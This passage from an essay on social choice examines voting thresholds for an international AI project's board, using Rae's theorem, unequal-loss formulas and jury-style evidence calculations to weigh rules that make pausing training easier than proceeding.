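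The drawback is that more members have to change their minds before a deadlocked project can proceed. With thresholds of 11 and 11, a project deadlocked at 5–10 can proceed only after six members switch sides. If the board raised both thresholds to 13, so that three members could veto either option, a project deadlocked at 3–12 could proceed only after ten members switched.

The usual way to deal with a deadlock is to leave the status quo in force. Douglas Rae, a political scientist whom Goodin and List quote at length, warned in 1975 that this amounts to choosing an outcome. He thought it shallow to suppose that a group can postpone a legal choice, because not deciding either tacitly permits something or continues an existing rule. He challenged his readers to find a way to postpone deciding whether abortion is legal that they could explain to a pregnant woman. Similarly, a board split 5–10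 over a running project may record that it reached no decision, but the training continues, as the five wanted.

Leaving the status quo in force also assumes that members agree on what it is. Suppose the charter says that the next training run starts automatically on Monday, and the board meets on Friday. One member thinks the status quo is that the computers are idle, and another thinks it is the schedule. If the thresholds are 11 and 11 and the vote is 8 to 7, neither side reaches its threshold, so whoever rules on what the status quo is decides whether the run starts. Goodin and List describe a similar problem in the European Union, where existing policy differs between member states and picking any one of them as the default would be arbitrary. The example board avoids this argument because its result does not depend on what is in force. This is an advantage of direction bias, although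 simple majority has it too.

A group can give one voter a casting vote or send the question to a separate procedure instead of falling back on the status quo. Goodin and List prefer a separate procedure and propose two.

Their first proposal is that judges, or some other authority, work out what follows from decisions that large majorities have already made. Suppose 11 of the 15 board members accept that a model failed its security test, and 11, not necessarily the same people, accept that a failed test requires a pause. At least seven members accept both statements, since 11 + 11 − 15 = 7, and if those seven are consistent, they also accept that training must pause. At most eight members can then reject the conclusion, so an arbiter who orders a pause cannot be going against 11 members. If the threshold were ten, only five members might accept both statements, and the other ten, enough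 to meet the threshold, could reject the conclusion.

In general, Goodin and List require a majority larger than (s − 1)/s, where s is the number of connected propositions. In a group of 15, that means at least 11 votes for three propositions, 12 for four and 14 for eight, so the method suits only short chains of reasoning. The method also allows the arbiter to order a pause that eight members, a simple majority, oppose. Each of the eight would have accepted either the rule about failed tests or the finding that this model failed, but not both.

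The second proposal is based on how appeals courts handle ties. When such a court splits evenly, the lower court's judgment stands, whichever way it went. Goodin and List argue that this rule favours a decision-maker rather than an outcome, and they suggest that a federation could likewise leave deadlocked questions to its member states. The US Supreme Court did something similar in 1997 when it left each state to decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide, neither recognising a right to it nor prohibiting it.

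An international AI project could handle some releases by letting each government decide whether to allow the model on its own territory. This would not work for a shared training run, which cannot continue for some members while it is paused for others, so someone has to decide for all of them.

A voting rule can also set a third outcome for deadlocks. Goodin and List imagine a drug for a mild complaint. The state licenses it if 90 percent certain that it works, bans it if 90 percent certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. Similarly, a board could require 11 votes to release a model publicly and 11 to withhold it, and otherwise release it only to a small group of approved users. Neither public release nor withholding would then have an advantage, and the existing policy would not affect the result. The arrangement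 is fair only if members regard restricted release as a middle course, and those who think it is worse than both alternatives will not see it that way.

### Minorities that set the agenda

Vermeule distinguishes supermajority rules, which let a minority block change, from submajority rules, which let a minority bring it about. Five members of the example board use a submajority rule in this way when they halt a training run.

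Rules that let a minority take formal action are more common than one might expect. Sixteen US senators can file a petition to end debate, and the minority on a House committee can call witnesses at a hearing. In some US states, a set share of the electorate can put a question on the ballot or force a recall vote on an elected official. International organisations often let a minority of members call an emergency session.

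Almost all of these put a matter on the agenda and leave the result to somebody else. The senators' petition leads to a vote, and the recall petition leads to an election that the official may win. The Seven Member Rule comes closest to a final outcome of anything on Vermeule's list. It lets a minority of certain congressional committees require the executive branch to hand over information, and a later majority cannot undo the disclosure.

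The Supreme Court's "Rule of Four" does not go as far. Vermeule notes in *The Moral Force of Majority Rule* that four justices can have the Court hear a case even when the other five vote against taking it. But the legal scholar Akhil Amar points out in *America's Unwritten Constitution* that five justices can dismiss a case at any time, even if the other four strongly object, so the minority's power is still subject to majority rule.

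In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule says that a rule could in principle let fewer than half of all members act in a choice between two options, but that such rules are rare. Przeworski could not find an example, which fits Vermeule's claim, though neither of them counted systematically.

Vermeule defends submajority rules because they let a minority force a majority to explain itself in public. For example, four justices who suspect that the Court has contradicted an earlier ruling can make the other five confront the inconsistency. This is a good reason to let five board members demand a meeting, a recorded vote or the full test results, but it does not justify letting them keep training paused after the other ten have answered every question.

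Besides protective rules like the board's requirement of 11 votes to resume, Vermeule suggests keeping later majorities from undoing a minority's decision by reserving submajority rules for decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as releasing information to the public. That remedy suits a pause badly, because a paused project can usually restart. An AI board's closest equivalent to releasing information is publishing a model so that anyone can copy it, and few people who want easier pauses would want five members to be able to do that. Vermeule argues only that such a decision would last, which is not a reason to leave it to a minority.

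A board could keep the agenda-setting part and drop the rest. Five members could halt training for two weeks, and the whole board would then decide by simple majority. A proposed amendment to the US Constitution works in much this way. If a quarter of either house of Congress objected to a proposed federal regulation, the regulation would need majority votes in both houses. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* warns that the most extreme members of both parties might object to every rule they disliked, including rules that loosen regulation, and that Congress would not have time to vote on them all.

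The AI board would face the same temptation. Five determined members could call a new two-week halt on the day the last one ended. Amar's argument about the US Senate applies here. The filibuster lets 41 senators keep a typical bill from a final vote even when the other 59 want to pass it. Amar accepts a rule that guarantees the minority a fair chance to argue its case, but says that once opponents can stall indefinitely, it has become a rule about decisions rather than debate. A temporary pause needs a similar limit, such as one halt per training run unless new test results appear.

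The formal thresholds may also matter less than the rule for changing them. Amar argues that a simple majority of the Senate may abolish the filibuster at any time, and Vermeule describes how a threat to do so can work. In 2006, 42 senators voted against confirming Samuel Alito to the Supreme Court, enough to sustain a filibuster, yet they let the vote go ahead. Vermeule says this was because the majority had hinted that it would change or ignore the rule, and because the public case for a straightforward vote was hard to resist. If eight members of the AI board can amend its charter, the ten who lose a vote on release can immediately lower the threshold and vote again. If amendments also take 11 votes, the five who blocked the release can block that change too.

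## Rae's argument that simple majority overrules people least often

If changing the charter takes 11 votes, members may be stuck with a threshold they come to regret, so they have good reason to choose it carefully at the start. At that point nobody knows which models the project will build or what the tests will find. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) concluded that a member in this position should want simple majority, because it gives her the best chance of getting her way.

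Rae appeals to what the members themselves want from a rule, so the objector can use this argument without relying on May's conditions.

### Two ways to lose a vote

Rae defines a voting rule by its threshold k, the smallest number of members who can impose a policy. A committee of n members therefore has n possible rules. He complains that political theorists had mostly discussed only three of them, those that require the agreement of one person, more than half the members, or everyone. A board of 15 has 12 other thresholds, including the 11 used by the example board.

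Rae calls the member who is choosing the threshold "Ego". Ego loses a vote when she supports a motion that fails or opposes one that passes, and she wants the threshold that makes losing least likely. At a threshold of 1, no motion she supports can fail, but any colleague can impose a policy on her. At a threshold of 15, nothing can pass without her vote, but any colleague can block what she wants.

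### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose the motion is to proceed. Each member supports it with probability p, independently of the others, and X is the number of supporters among the other n − 1 members. If Ego supports the motion, she loses when at most k − 2 others join her. If she opposes it, she loses when at least k others support it. Her chance of losing is therefore

L(k) = p·P(X ≤ k−2) + (1−p)·P(X ≥ k).

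Raising the threshold by one vote changes this by

L(k+1) − L(k) = p·P(X = k−1) − (1−p)·P(X = k).

The first term covers cases where Ego and k − 1 others support the motion, which was enough to pass it before but no longer is. The second covers cases where she opposes it and exactly k others support it, so the higher threshold keeps her from losing.

Because the members vote independently, P(X = j) = C(n−1, j)·pʲ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ, where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to pick j supporters from the other n − 1 members. Putting this into the previous line gives

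L(k+1) − L(k) = pᵏ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ·[C(n−1, k−1) − C(n−1, k)].

Since C(n−1, k) = C(n−1, k−1) × (n − k)/k, the difference in brackets is positive exactly when k > n − k, which means k > n/2. The factor in front of the brackets is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so p affects the size of Ego's gain or loss from a higher threshold but not its sign.

On a board of 15, raising the threshold from 7 to 8 makes Ego less likely to lose, and raising it from 8 to 9 makes her more likely to. Her best threshold is 8, which is simple majority. (On a board of 16, thresholds of 8 and 9 are equally good.)

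Rae found the result by counting combinations of supporters, assuming each member was as likely to vote yes as no. The political scientist Michael Taylor gave the general proof in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969). He showed that simple majority is the only threshold that minimises a typical member's chance of losing when future preferences are unknown and members vote independently.

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the outcome only when exactly k members support the motion. The motion then fails instead of passing, so the k supporters lose rather than the n − k opponents. If k is more than half the board, the higher threshold therefore makes more people lose, and Ego is as likely as anyone else to be one of them.

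### What a threshold of 11 costs

The table gives Ego's chance of losing a vote on a board of 15.

| Chance that each member favours proceeding | 8 votes to proceed | 11 votes to proceed | 15 votes to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 36.7% | 48.2% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 24.4% | 76.5% |

When members are evenly split on average, Ego loses about 39.5 percent of votes under simple majority, 46.9 percent on the example board and almost exactly half under unanimity. An average of 5.9 members lose each vote under simple majority, compared with 7.0 on the example board. On the example board, one more member loses at 8–7, three more at 9–6 and five more at 10–5, and these three counts account for the whole difference.

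The higher threshold's effect on Ego's chance of losing depends on how often those counts come up. If each member has a 60 percent chance of favouring proceeding, they are common, and the threshold of 11 adds 11.5 percentage points. If each has a 20 percent chance, almost every vote goes against proceeding under either rule, so the threshold hardly matters.

At 80 percent, unanimity makes Ego lose three votes out of four, because she usually wants to proceed and somebody almost always objects. She would do better under a rule that always did the opposite of what unanimity required. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) argue that any acceptable rule should avoid this failure by ensuring that at least one person gets her way more than half the time, however members' preferences are distributed. They prove that, for an odd number of voters, simple majority is the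 only rule that guarantees this while counting everyone's vote equally.

The example board can fail their test too. Suppose every vote is 10–5 for proceeding, with the five opponents chosen at random each time. The board always pauses, so each member loses two votes out of three on average. All 15 would be better off under a board that always proceeded.

Rae's argument also counts against the rule that protects only the status quo. If pausing and proceeding each require 11 votes, Ego again has a 46.9 percent chance of losing on an evenly split board, whichever motion is before it. The argument is therefore an objection to special majorities in general, and an objector who wants to single out the bias towards pausing needs a further argument.

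### The chance of casting the deciding vote

When p is one half, Ego's chance of losing has a close link to her chance of deciding the result. Her vote is decisive if exactly k − 1 of the others support the motion, and she then gets her way. Otherwise the others have already settled the matter, and she is as likely to dislike the result as to like it. So

L(k) = ½·[1 − P(X = k−1)].

Under simple majority her vote decides the result 20.9 percent of the time, and she loses half of the remaining 79.1 percent. Her vote decides the result only 6.1 percent of the time at a threshold of 11, and once in 16,384 votes under unanimity.

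In research on voting power, the Rae index is a voter's chance of getting her way, and the Banzhaf–Penrose index is her chance of being decisive. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) relates both to the same underlying quantity when votes are independent and each is equally likely to go either way.

When members lean one way, the threshold that makes a member decisive most often is not the one under which she loses least often. If each member has an 80 percent chance of favouring proceeding, Ego is most likely to be decisive at a threshold of 12 or 13, where her vote decides the outcome a quarter of the time. Under simple majority, it does so in fewer than one vote in a hundred. Yet she loses least often under simple majority, because her colleagues usually vote for what she wants anyway. A defender might therefore say truthfully that a threshold of 11 makes each vote more likely to be decisive,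 but members of this board would also lose more often.

### Where the assumptions hold

Rae's conclusion rests on four assumptions.

- Members do not know which side of future votes they will be on.
- They vote independently of one another.
- Supporting a motion that fails is as bad as opposing one that passes.
- Every member's losses count equally.

The first is doubtful for an AI project. A government that has paid for the computers can probably guess that it will often want to use them, and a member with a long record of warning about AI can guess the opposite. Even a moderate leaning changes which threshold is best. Suppose Ego expects to favour proceeding in 30 percent of votes, while each of her colleagues is evenly split. Her best threshold is then 11, the same as the example board's, which cuts her chance of losing from 39.5 percent under simple majority to 29.3 percent. A colleague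 who expects to favour proceeding in 70 percent of votes, with everyone else evenly split, would lose 64.6 percent of the time under that threshold. He would choose a threshold of 5.

Simple majority still does best for the group as a whole when members differ in their chance of supporting the status quo. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, report that Rae's successors extended his result this way. But the members no longer agree on which rule they want. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study groups that vote on their own voting rule. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative would defeat it in a vote held under that rule. Some groups have no self-stable rule, so members with different expectations may keep reopening the question of which rule to use.

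Nakada and colleagues imagine voters who all accept a two-thirds rule because each side expects more than two thirds of the group to agree with it. At least one side is mistaken, so if governments signed an AI charter for that reason, their signatures would be weak evidence that the rule serves them all.

The assumption that members vote independently is doubtful too, but Rae's conclusion depends on it less than it seems to. Board members read the same test results, so an alarming result would probably move many votes at once. Schmitz and Tröger give the similar example of a military threat that makes everyone more inclined to support defence spending. The explanation in terms of people still works, because it uses only the number of members on each side, not why they are there. Nakada and colleagues set out the general theorem, which they name after Rae, Taylor and the economist Marc Fleurbaey.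 It implies that simple majority gives the largest expected number of people their way under every distribution of preferences, including those in which votes move together.

Under simple majority, the same people can lose every time. In *Majority rule*, Hyland imagines a group of Reds, who always vote together, and Blues, who always vote against them. Suppose the AI board has eight Reds and seven Blues, and the Reds want to proceed half the time. Under simple majority, the Blues lose every vote. If proceeding takes 11 votes, every vote ends in a pause. The average number of losers rises from 7 to 7.5, but the Reds and the Blues each lose half the time.

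Someone drafting the charter without knowing her colour might reasonably prefer the second arrangement, even though Rae's measure favours the first, because she would accept a slightly higher chance of losing any given vote to avoid the risk of losing them all. This is a weakness in his argument, but it doesn't much help a defender of easy pauses. A board that needed only 5 votes to proceed would spread the losses just as evenly, since every vote would then end in proceeding.

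Rae's calculation assumes that members vote independently, but they may also have a reason not to. Rae notes that in a committee of five under simple majority, each member gets her way 11 times in 16. If three of them first vote among themselves and then all support the result, they each get their way 12 times in 16. On the AI board under simple majority, eight members who voted as a group in this way would raise their chance of success from 60.5 to 63.7 percent, while the chance for the other seven would fall to 50 percent.

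The number of votes the board holds also matters. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter on Econlib, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that a voting rule can be analysed only through its results over a series of issues. Hyland adds that frequencies come close to probabilities only over large numbers of cases, which he puts at more than 1,000, and that a group may never face that many big issues. In an AI project that makes four major release decisions, Ego's risk on each vote is still lower under simple majority, but she can't count on her wins and losses evening out. With an evenly split board and independent decisions, her chance of losing all four votes is 2.4 percent under simple majority and 4.9 percent at a threshold of 11.

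### When the stakes are unequal

Rae assumed that members feel equally strongly about every issue, because he thought comparing how strongly people feel was intractable. Few people would make that assumption about AI. But stakes can be unequal in several ways, most of which give no reason to make pausing easier than proceeding.

Some members may have more at stake than others, and the theorem named after Rae, Taylor and Fleurbaey covers this case by giving those members more votes. If one government stands to gain or lose three times as much as another from every decision, it might have three votes to the other's one. The option with more than half of the weighted votes would still win, so the rule would treat pausing and proceeding alike.

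A minority may also care more than the majority about an issue. In Hyland's example, 51 percent of a community slightly prefer a policy that would be a disaster for the other 49 percent. Schmitz and Tröger study such cases when each option is equally likely to have the passionate minority behind it. They find that tossing a coin unless one side has a large enough majority can then serve everyone better than simple majority. On the AI board, such a rule might follow any side with at least 11 votes and toss a coin for any count from 10–5 to 5–10. Few people would want to release a powerful model on a coin toss, but the result shows that passionate minorities can justify departing from simple majority without justifying a bias towards one option.

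Rae's model can favor an unequal threshold only if supporting a motion that fails is worse than opposing one that passes, or the reverse. Rae allowed for this. He thought a conservative might give more weight to unwanted change than to an unwanted lack of change, and he called such attitudes "positional preferences". According to Schmitz and Tröger, these preferences can make any qualified majority the best rule. The defender can therefore express the claim that wrongly proceeding does more harm than wrongly pausing within Rae's model, as a claim about the sizes of the two losses.

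Rae also assumes that Ego cares about getting her way. That assumption suits a vote about tastes or interests, but a member of an AI board who votes to release a model may want it released only if it is safe. If five colleagues overrule her and later tests show that the model was dangerous, she will probably be glad she lost. For members like her, the harm comes from bad decisions. They could still choose a rule that overrules them more often, but only if they believed that the minority is right often enough to make up for the times it is wrong.

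### How Rae's argument differs from May's

May requires a voting rule to be neutral. Rae instead compares all 15 thresholds on the board, 14 of which are not neutral, to find the one that makes Ego lose least often. The neutral threshold does best because he counts both kinds of loss equally. Schmitz and Tröger likewise note that in their model, equal treatment of voters and options follows from maximising members' expected gains. They add that May's third property, positive responsiveness, has no counterpart in the model. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan class Rae's case for majority rule as consequentialist and contrast it with arguments from axioms such as May's.

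A defender who says that a board has no duty to treat its options equally has therefore answered May but not Rae. Rappaport's claim that voting rules must be justified by their results doesn't answer Rae either, because Rae's argument is about results. The defender has to dispute one of Rae's premises, and the most promising one to dispute is that the two kinds of loss are equally bad.

Rae's approach also measures how much each departure from simple majority raises Ego's chance of losing. On an evenly split board, the increase is 1.3 percentage points for a threshold of 9 and 7.4 for a threshold of 11.

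An objector who relies on Rae, unlike one who relies on May, has to claim that outvoted members who wanted to release a model suffer as much as outvoted members who wanted to withhold it. That may well be true if the model would have found a treatment for a common disease, but it probably isn't if the model could help someone build a weapon. In that case, the objector can no longer use Rae's theorem to show that the threshold should be 8.

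## How unequal losses change the best threshold

Rae's calculation gives a threshold of 8 because it counts every lost vote as equally bad. Suppose instead that a member who wants to proceed loses an amount a when the project pauses, and a member who wants to pause loses an amount b when it proceeds. If b is sufficiently larger than a, the threshold with the lowest expected loss rises above 8 and can reach the example board's 11. A defender who relies on this argument has to say how much larger b is.

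### From losses to a threshold

Let x of the n members vote to proceed. If the project proceeds, the n − x opponents lose b each, for a total of b(n − x). If it pauses, the x supporters lose a each, for a total of ax. Proceeding does less harm when

ax > b(n − x), or equivalently x > n·b/(a + b).

The best threshold is therefore the smallest whole number at or above n·b/(a + b). When this value is a whole number, a vote with exactly that many supporters causes equal losses whether it passes or fails, so the next threshold up is just as good.

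This threshold gives the less harmful option at every possible count, so it also has the lowest expected loss before the count is known. As in Rae's calculation, the best threshold doesn't depend on how likely members are to support proceeding. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* and warn that this may look wrong at first. People who are more likely to lose don't need a higher threshold to protect them, because more of them will vote against the proposal, and the count already includes those votes.

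On a board of 15, the formula gives these results.

| Votes to proceed | Votes to pause | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 to 0.5 times a |
| 8 | 8 | 0.88 to 1.14 times a |
| 9 | 7 | 1.14 to 1.5 times a |
| 10 | 6 | 1.5 to 2 times a |
| 11 | 5 | 2 to 2.75 times a |
| 12 | 4 | 2.75 to 4 times a |
| 13 | 3 | 4 to 6.5 times a |
| 14 | 2 | 6.5 to 14 times a |
| 15 | 1 | more than 14 times a |

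Defending the example board's threshold on these grounds means claiming that an opponent loses between 2 and 2.75 times as much when the project proceeds as a supporter loses when it pauses. Critics can ask where those numbers come from. Someone who thinks wrongly proceeding is only somewhat worse than wrongly pausing has a case for requiring 9 or 10 votes. Requiring unanimity would mean defending a ratio above 14.

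If the ratio is 2.5, raising the threshold from a simple majority to 11 votes reduces the expected loss per vote on an evenly split board from 10.4a to 7.4a. After a 10–5 vote, for example, the ten supporters would lose 10a in total from a pause, while the five opponents would lose 12.5a from proceeding. If the losses are equal, a simple majority gives a lower expected loss.

The formula can also lower the threshold for proceeding. Grüner and colleagues mention public spending on research into rare diseases, which may matter enormously to a few people and very little to everyone else. If an AI project had similar benefits and its supporters stood to lose 2.5 times as much as its opponents, 5 votes should be enough to proceed.

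### Members who have more at stake than others

If each member has, in advance, the same chances of gaining or losing any given amount, independently of the others, the best threshold found by the formula does at least as well as any other rule that treats members alike and gives them no reason to lie. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) show this in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*. The result also covers rules that let members report how strongly they feel.

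Schmitz and Tröger allow members' preferences to be correlated. Except in special cases, a threshold is still the best rule among those that treat members alike and make honesty each member's best policy whatever the others do. The best threshold then depends on the ratio in close votes. An alarming test result might increase the number of opponents and make each expect a larger loss. The average b across all votes would then be too high for a 10–5 vote, in which only five people are worried.

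Members of an international project are unlikely to all have the same amount to lose. Suppose a project has 15 members, and each member who wants to proceed loses 1 if the project pauses. Five members represent countries with weak defences against cyberattacks, and each of them loses 6 if the project proceeds against her wishes. Each of the other ten loses 1. If all 15 are equally likely to object, the average opponent loses about 2.7, and the best single threshold is 11 votes to proceed.

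That threshold still leads to both mistaken pauses and mistaken approvals. If five of the less exposed members object, the board pauses and the project's supporters lose 10, although the objectors would have lost only 5 if it had proceeded. If four of the exposed members object, the vote is 11–4 and the project proceeds, so the objectors lose 24, although the others would have lost only 11 from a pause.

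Unequal votes would avoid both mistakes. Each exposed member could have 7 votes and each of the others 2, with more than 40 of the 55 votes needed to proceed. Azrieli and Kim (2014) prove in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* that when members have private, independent stakes and nobody makes side payments, a weighted majority rule gives the highest total welfare possible without giving anyone a reason to lie. The weights depend on how much each member can expect to gain from getting her way. Unequal weights give up anonymity, because the rule no longer treats all members' votes alike.

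*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2003) models a union of countries. The number of votes each country should have depends on what its vote reveals about its people's wishes, while the best threshold depends on whether people in general have more to lose from a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no".

A board that insisted on equal votes could ask members how much they stood to lose, instead of only counting their votes. Azrieli and colleagues prove that this sometimes does better than any threshold when there are at least three members and their stakes differ. In their example, two members almost always stand either to gain 10 from a reform or to lose 100, while the third almost always stands to gain or lose 1. Each is as likely to favour the reform as to oppose it. A rule that only counts votes should require all three to agree, because a lone objector is probably one of the two who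 would lose 100. A rule that uses the members' reports can also approve the reform when two of them would gain 10 and the third would lose 1, which raises the expected total gain from about 2.6 to 5.

To keep members honest, however, the rule has to make odd decisions on reports that should almost never occur. It approves the project if all three members report a loss of 100. No AI board could adopt a rule that approves a project because all three governments predicted disaster. The rule also works only if everyone knows the odds of each gain and loss. If honest reporting has to be each member's best choice whatever the others do, the rule loses its advantage over a threshold.

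Charging members for strong claims doesn't solve the problem either. *Why Voting?* examines rules that use payments to make honesty the best policy in this stricter sense. If such a rule treats members alike, nobody can get the money back, so it is all wasted. A rule that treats members alike and wastes no money can do no more than a voting threshold can. This is a practical argument for thresholds, but it supports a threshold of 5 as much as one of 11.

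### Agreeing on the ratio

Even people who know the exact stakes often choose the wrong threshold. In an experiment, Grüner and colleagues told 130 participants how much members of a group of five might gain or lose from a proposal. The participants chose a voting rule before they learned how the proposal would affect them personally. In one example, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. The best threshold is then four votes, because if only three members benefit, they gain €6 in total while the other two lose €10.

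Participants chose higher thresholds when the possible losses were larger, but on average they adjusted by less than half as much as they should have. Only 34 percent of their choices were optimal, and 16 percent gave extra protection to the wrong side. They also tended to raise the threshold when losses became more likely, which is a mistake according to the formula. If everyone had then voted honestly, the chosen rules would have secured 63 percent of the available gains.

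The people drafting an AI charter would not have a list of stakes, and they would probably disagree about the ratio of b to a. Suppose half of them think b is four times a, and the other half think a is four times b. The first group would want to require 12 votes to proceed, and the second would want to require 3. They might average their estimates, but the result would depend on the unit they used. In units of a, the two estimates of b are 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1, so the best threshold is 11. In units of b, the average estimate of a is also about 2.1, so the best threshold is 5.

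Both calculations weight the two opinions equally, yet one produces the example board and the other its mirror image. To avoid this, the drafters have to estimate the two losses separately, in a common unit such as lives or money. If one group put b at 4 and a at 1, and the other put b at 1 and a at 4, both losses would average 2.5 and the best threshold would be 8.

Estimating *a* separately also makes it harder to treat a pause as harmless. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research may lead to the deaths of patients it would have helped, and delaying one that makes businesses more productive costs people income. A defender who counts lives lost to misuse of a model has to count these losses too.

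Unlike the harm from a dangerous release, the harm from a pause grows over time, so the best threshold depends on the pause's length. Suppose proceeding means a loss of 12 for each opponent, and pausing means a loss of 1 a month for each supporter. If the alternative to proceeding is a one-month pause, the formula requires 14 votes to proceed, so two members can impose the pause. Imposing a five-month pause takes five members, and a year's pause takes eight. These figures assume that even the shortest pause is long enough to find and fix whatever is wrong with the model. If it isn't, a short pause prevents little harm, although it also causes little. Still, the defender has a better case for letting a few members stop the project briefly than for letting them stop it indefinitely.

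The ratio also depends on which losses the drafters count. If a supporter would lose a bonus when the project pauses, the formula treats that money like any other loss. The drafters might decide to ignore it because they think private profit should not influence decisions about public safety. They would then have to decide whether to also ignore an opponent's loss from a fall in a rival company's share price.

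### Losses outside the board

Most of the people whom a powerful model would help or harm are not on the board. Let D be the total loss to outsiders if the project proceeds and C their total loss if it pauses. Adding these to the earlier comparison changes the best threshold to the smallest whole number at or above

(n·b + D − C)/(a + b).

Suppose a and b are both 1, so the members have equal stakes. If outsiders would lose 6 more from proceeding than from pausing, the best threshold is 11. The defender can therefore justify the example board without claiming that members who oppose release have more to lose than members who support it. But if outsiders would lose 6 more from pausing, perhaps because many of them are waiting for a treatment, the best threshold is 5.

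When outside losses are much larger than this, the vote stops mattering. If D exceeds C by more than 15, the project should pause even after a 15–0 vote to proceed, and if C exceeds D by more than 15, it should proceed even if nobody votes for it. For a model with millions of users, the outside losses would almost always be that large. The members' own gains and losses are then too small to change the best decision, so their votes are useful only as evidence of how it would affect everyone else.

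Barberà and Jackson measure what a country would gain from a proposal by the surplus of supporters over opponents. If 62 percent of its people favour the proposal and 38 percent oppose it, the surplus is 24 percent. A country's best weight is the expected surplus when its representative votes "yes", so a bigger population doesn't always deserve proportionally more votes. Suppose two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three. Votes in proportion to population let the third country decide everything, even when its own people are split two to one. Giving each country one vote instead raises expected total welfare from 1.5 to 1.75.

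This method counts only people who have a representative. If an international AI project included ten governments, their votes would be weak evidence of how a release would affect people in other countries, who might have the weakest defences or the greatest need for the model's benefits. The drafters could estimate these outsiders' losses and include them in D and C. But the threshold would then depend on the drafters' own judgement of what is good for outsiders, and a critic who judged differently could ask for a different threshold.

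Extreme scenarios make such judgements very hard to check. Suppose a defender says that proceeding has one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, which could easily outweigh the ordinary losses from delay and lead to a rule that proceeding requires a unanimous vote. A critic replies that pausing has one chance in 100,000 of depriving humanity of a discovery that would have prevented a catastrophe of the same size. The expected loss from pausing is then 80,000 lives. With b = 8,000 and a = 80,000, two votes would be enough to proceed.

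Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the threshold would depend on which scenarios the drafters had thought to include. They can still consider the possibility of catastrophe, but a catastrophe's size alone cannot justify a particular threshold, because someone also has to show that it is more likely under one option than the other. Nitzan and Nitzan observe that people usually accept departures from majority rule when the options have very different and irreversible long-run results, but we can't get the missing ratio from irreversibility either.

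### When members want the same thing

So far, members have voted for whatever would leave them better off. But if they all want to release the model only if it is safe, and disagree only about whether it is, a dangerous release hurts those who voted for it as much as those who voted against it. The losses then don't depend on how many members were outvoted, so the formula with a and b doesn't apply, and the votes matter as evidence of whether the model is safe.

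Goodin and List calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the vote, and each member independently judges correctly 60 percent of the time. Each vote to release then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote to withhold divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the margin between the two sides, and a margin of m votes for release gives odds of 1.5ᵐ to 1.

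If the board requires 95 percent confidence that the model is safe, the odds must exceed 19 to 1. The margin must therefore be larger than log 19/log 1.5, or about 7.26. When 15 people vote, the margin is always odd, so it must be at least 9. An 11–4 vote gives 94.5 percent confidence, so the board needs a vote of at least 12–3, which gives 97.5 percent.

Less reliable members need a larger majority. If members are right only 55 percent of the time, even this standard requires a unanimous vote, but if they are right 70 percent of the time, a 10–5 vote meets it. A board with better tests or better judges could therefore lower its threshold without lowering its standard of proof.

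The harm from each mistake determines how much confidence the board should require. Let A be the harm from withholding a safe model and B the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Release has the lower expected harm when the probability that the model is safe exceeds B/(A + B), so a 95 percent standard makes sense if B is 19 times A.

If members are right 60 percent of the time, the example board's threshold of 11 is best when B is between about 7.6 and 17 times A. When members voted for their own interests, the same threshold was best at a ratio between 2 and 2.75. Supporters of that threshold therefore have to say whether they expect members to vote as judges or as interested parties. The threshold is harder to defend if members are more reliable judges, because at 70 percent reliability it is best only if B is at least 69 times A.

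Goodin and List apply the same standard of proof to both options, which on this board would mean 12 votes to release and 12 to withhold. A board that applies it only to release has thresholds of 12 and 4, and must explain why withholding needs no proof. The reason could be harm, or that the model was not equally likely to be safe or unsafe to begin with. In the second case, as Goodin and List note, an equal standard of proof can justify an unequal rule. If only one in five models at this stage of testing turns out to be safe, the board needs a 10–5 vote just to make safety more likely than not.

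This reasoning can count the same caution twice. A member who knows that most models at this stage are unsafe will probably take that into account before voting, and the threshold should not then correct for it again. A member who votes for release only when she is 95 percent sure the model is safe has also already applied some of the caution that the threshold is meant to add. If all 15 members do that, a 10–5 vote is much stronger evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

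But when members rely on the same information, their votes are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a 12–3 vote for release includes ten members who follow one safety report, which is right 60 percent of the time. Their ten votes count as one independent judgement. With the other two supporters, there are three judgements for release and three against, so the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Even if all 15 members voted for release, with ten of them following the report, the model would have only a 92 percent chance of being safe, below the standard that a 12–3 vote was supposed to meet.

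## Unanimity and those who gain from the status quo

A board that chooses its threshold by weighing losses can knowingly harm five members whenever the other ten would lose more from the alternative. As Buchanan and Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a group can rule out such harm only by requiring everyone to agree. By that standard, the example board's threshold of 11 votes to proceed is too low, and a simple majority is worse. Critics answer that unanimity also leaves somebody unprotected, because some policy still applies when a group fails to agree.

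### What unanimity protects

An external cost is one that a person's conduct imposes on someone else. Economists' usual examples are private, such as smoke from a factory, but in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* Buchanan and Tullock apply the idea to voting. Members who lose a majority vote have to accept a decision they could not prevent, without any claim to compensation. Another chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, plots the costs that a person expects others to impose on her against the number of people who must agree. The curve reaches zero only when everyone must agree, since she can then veto anything that would hurt her.

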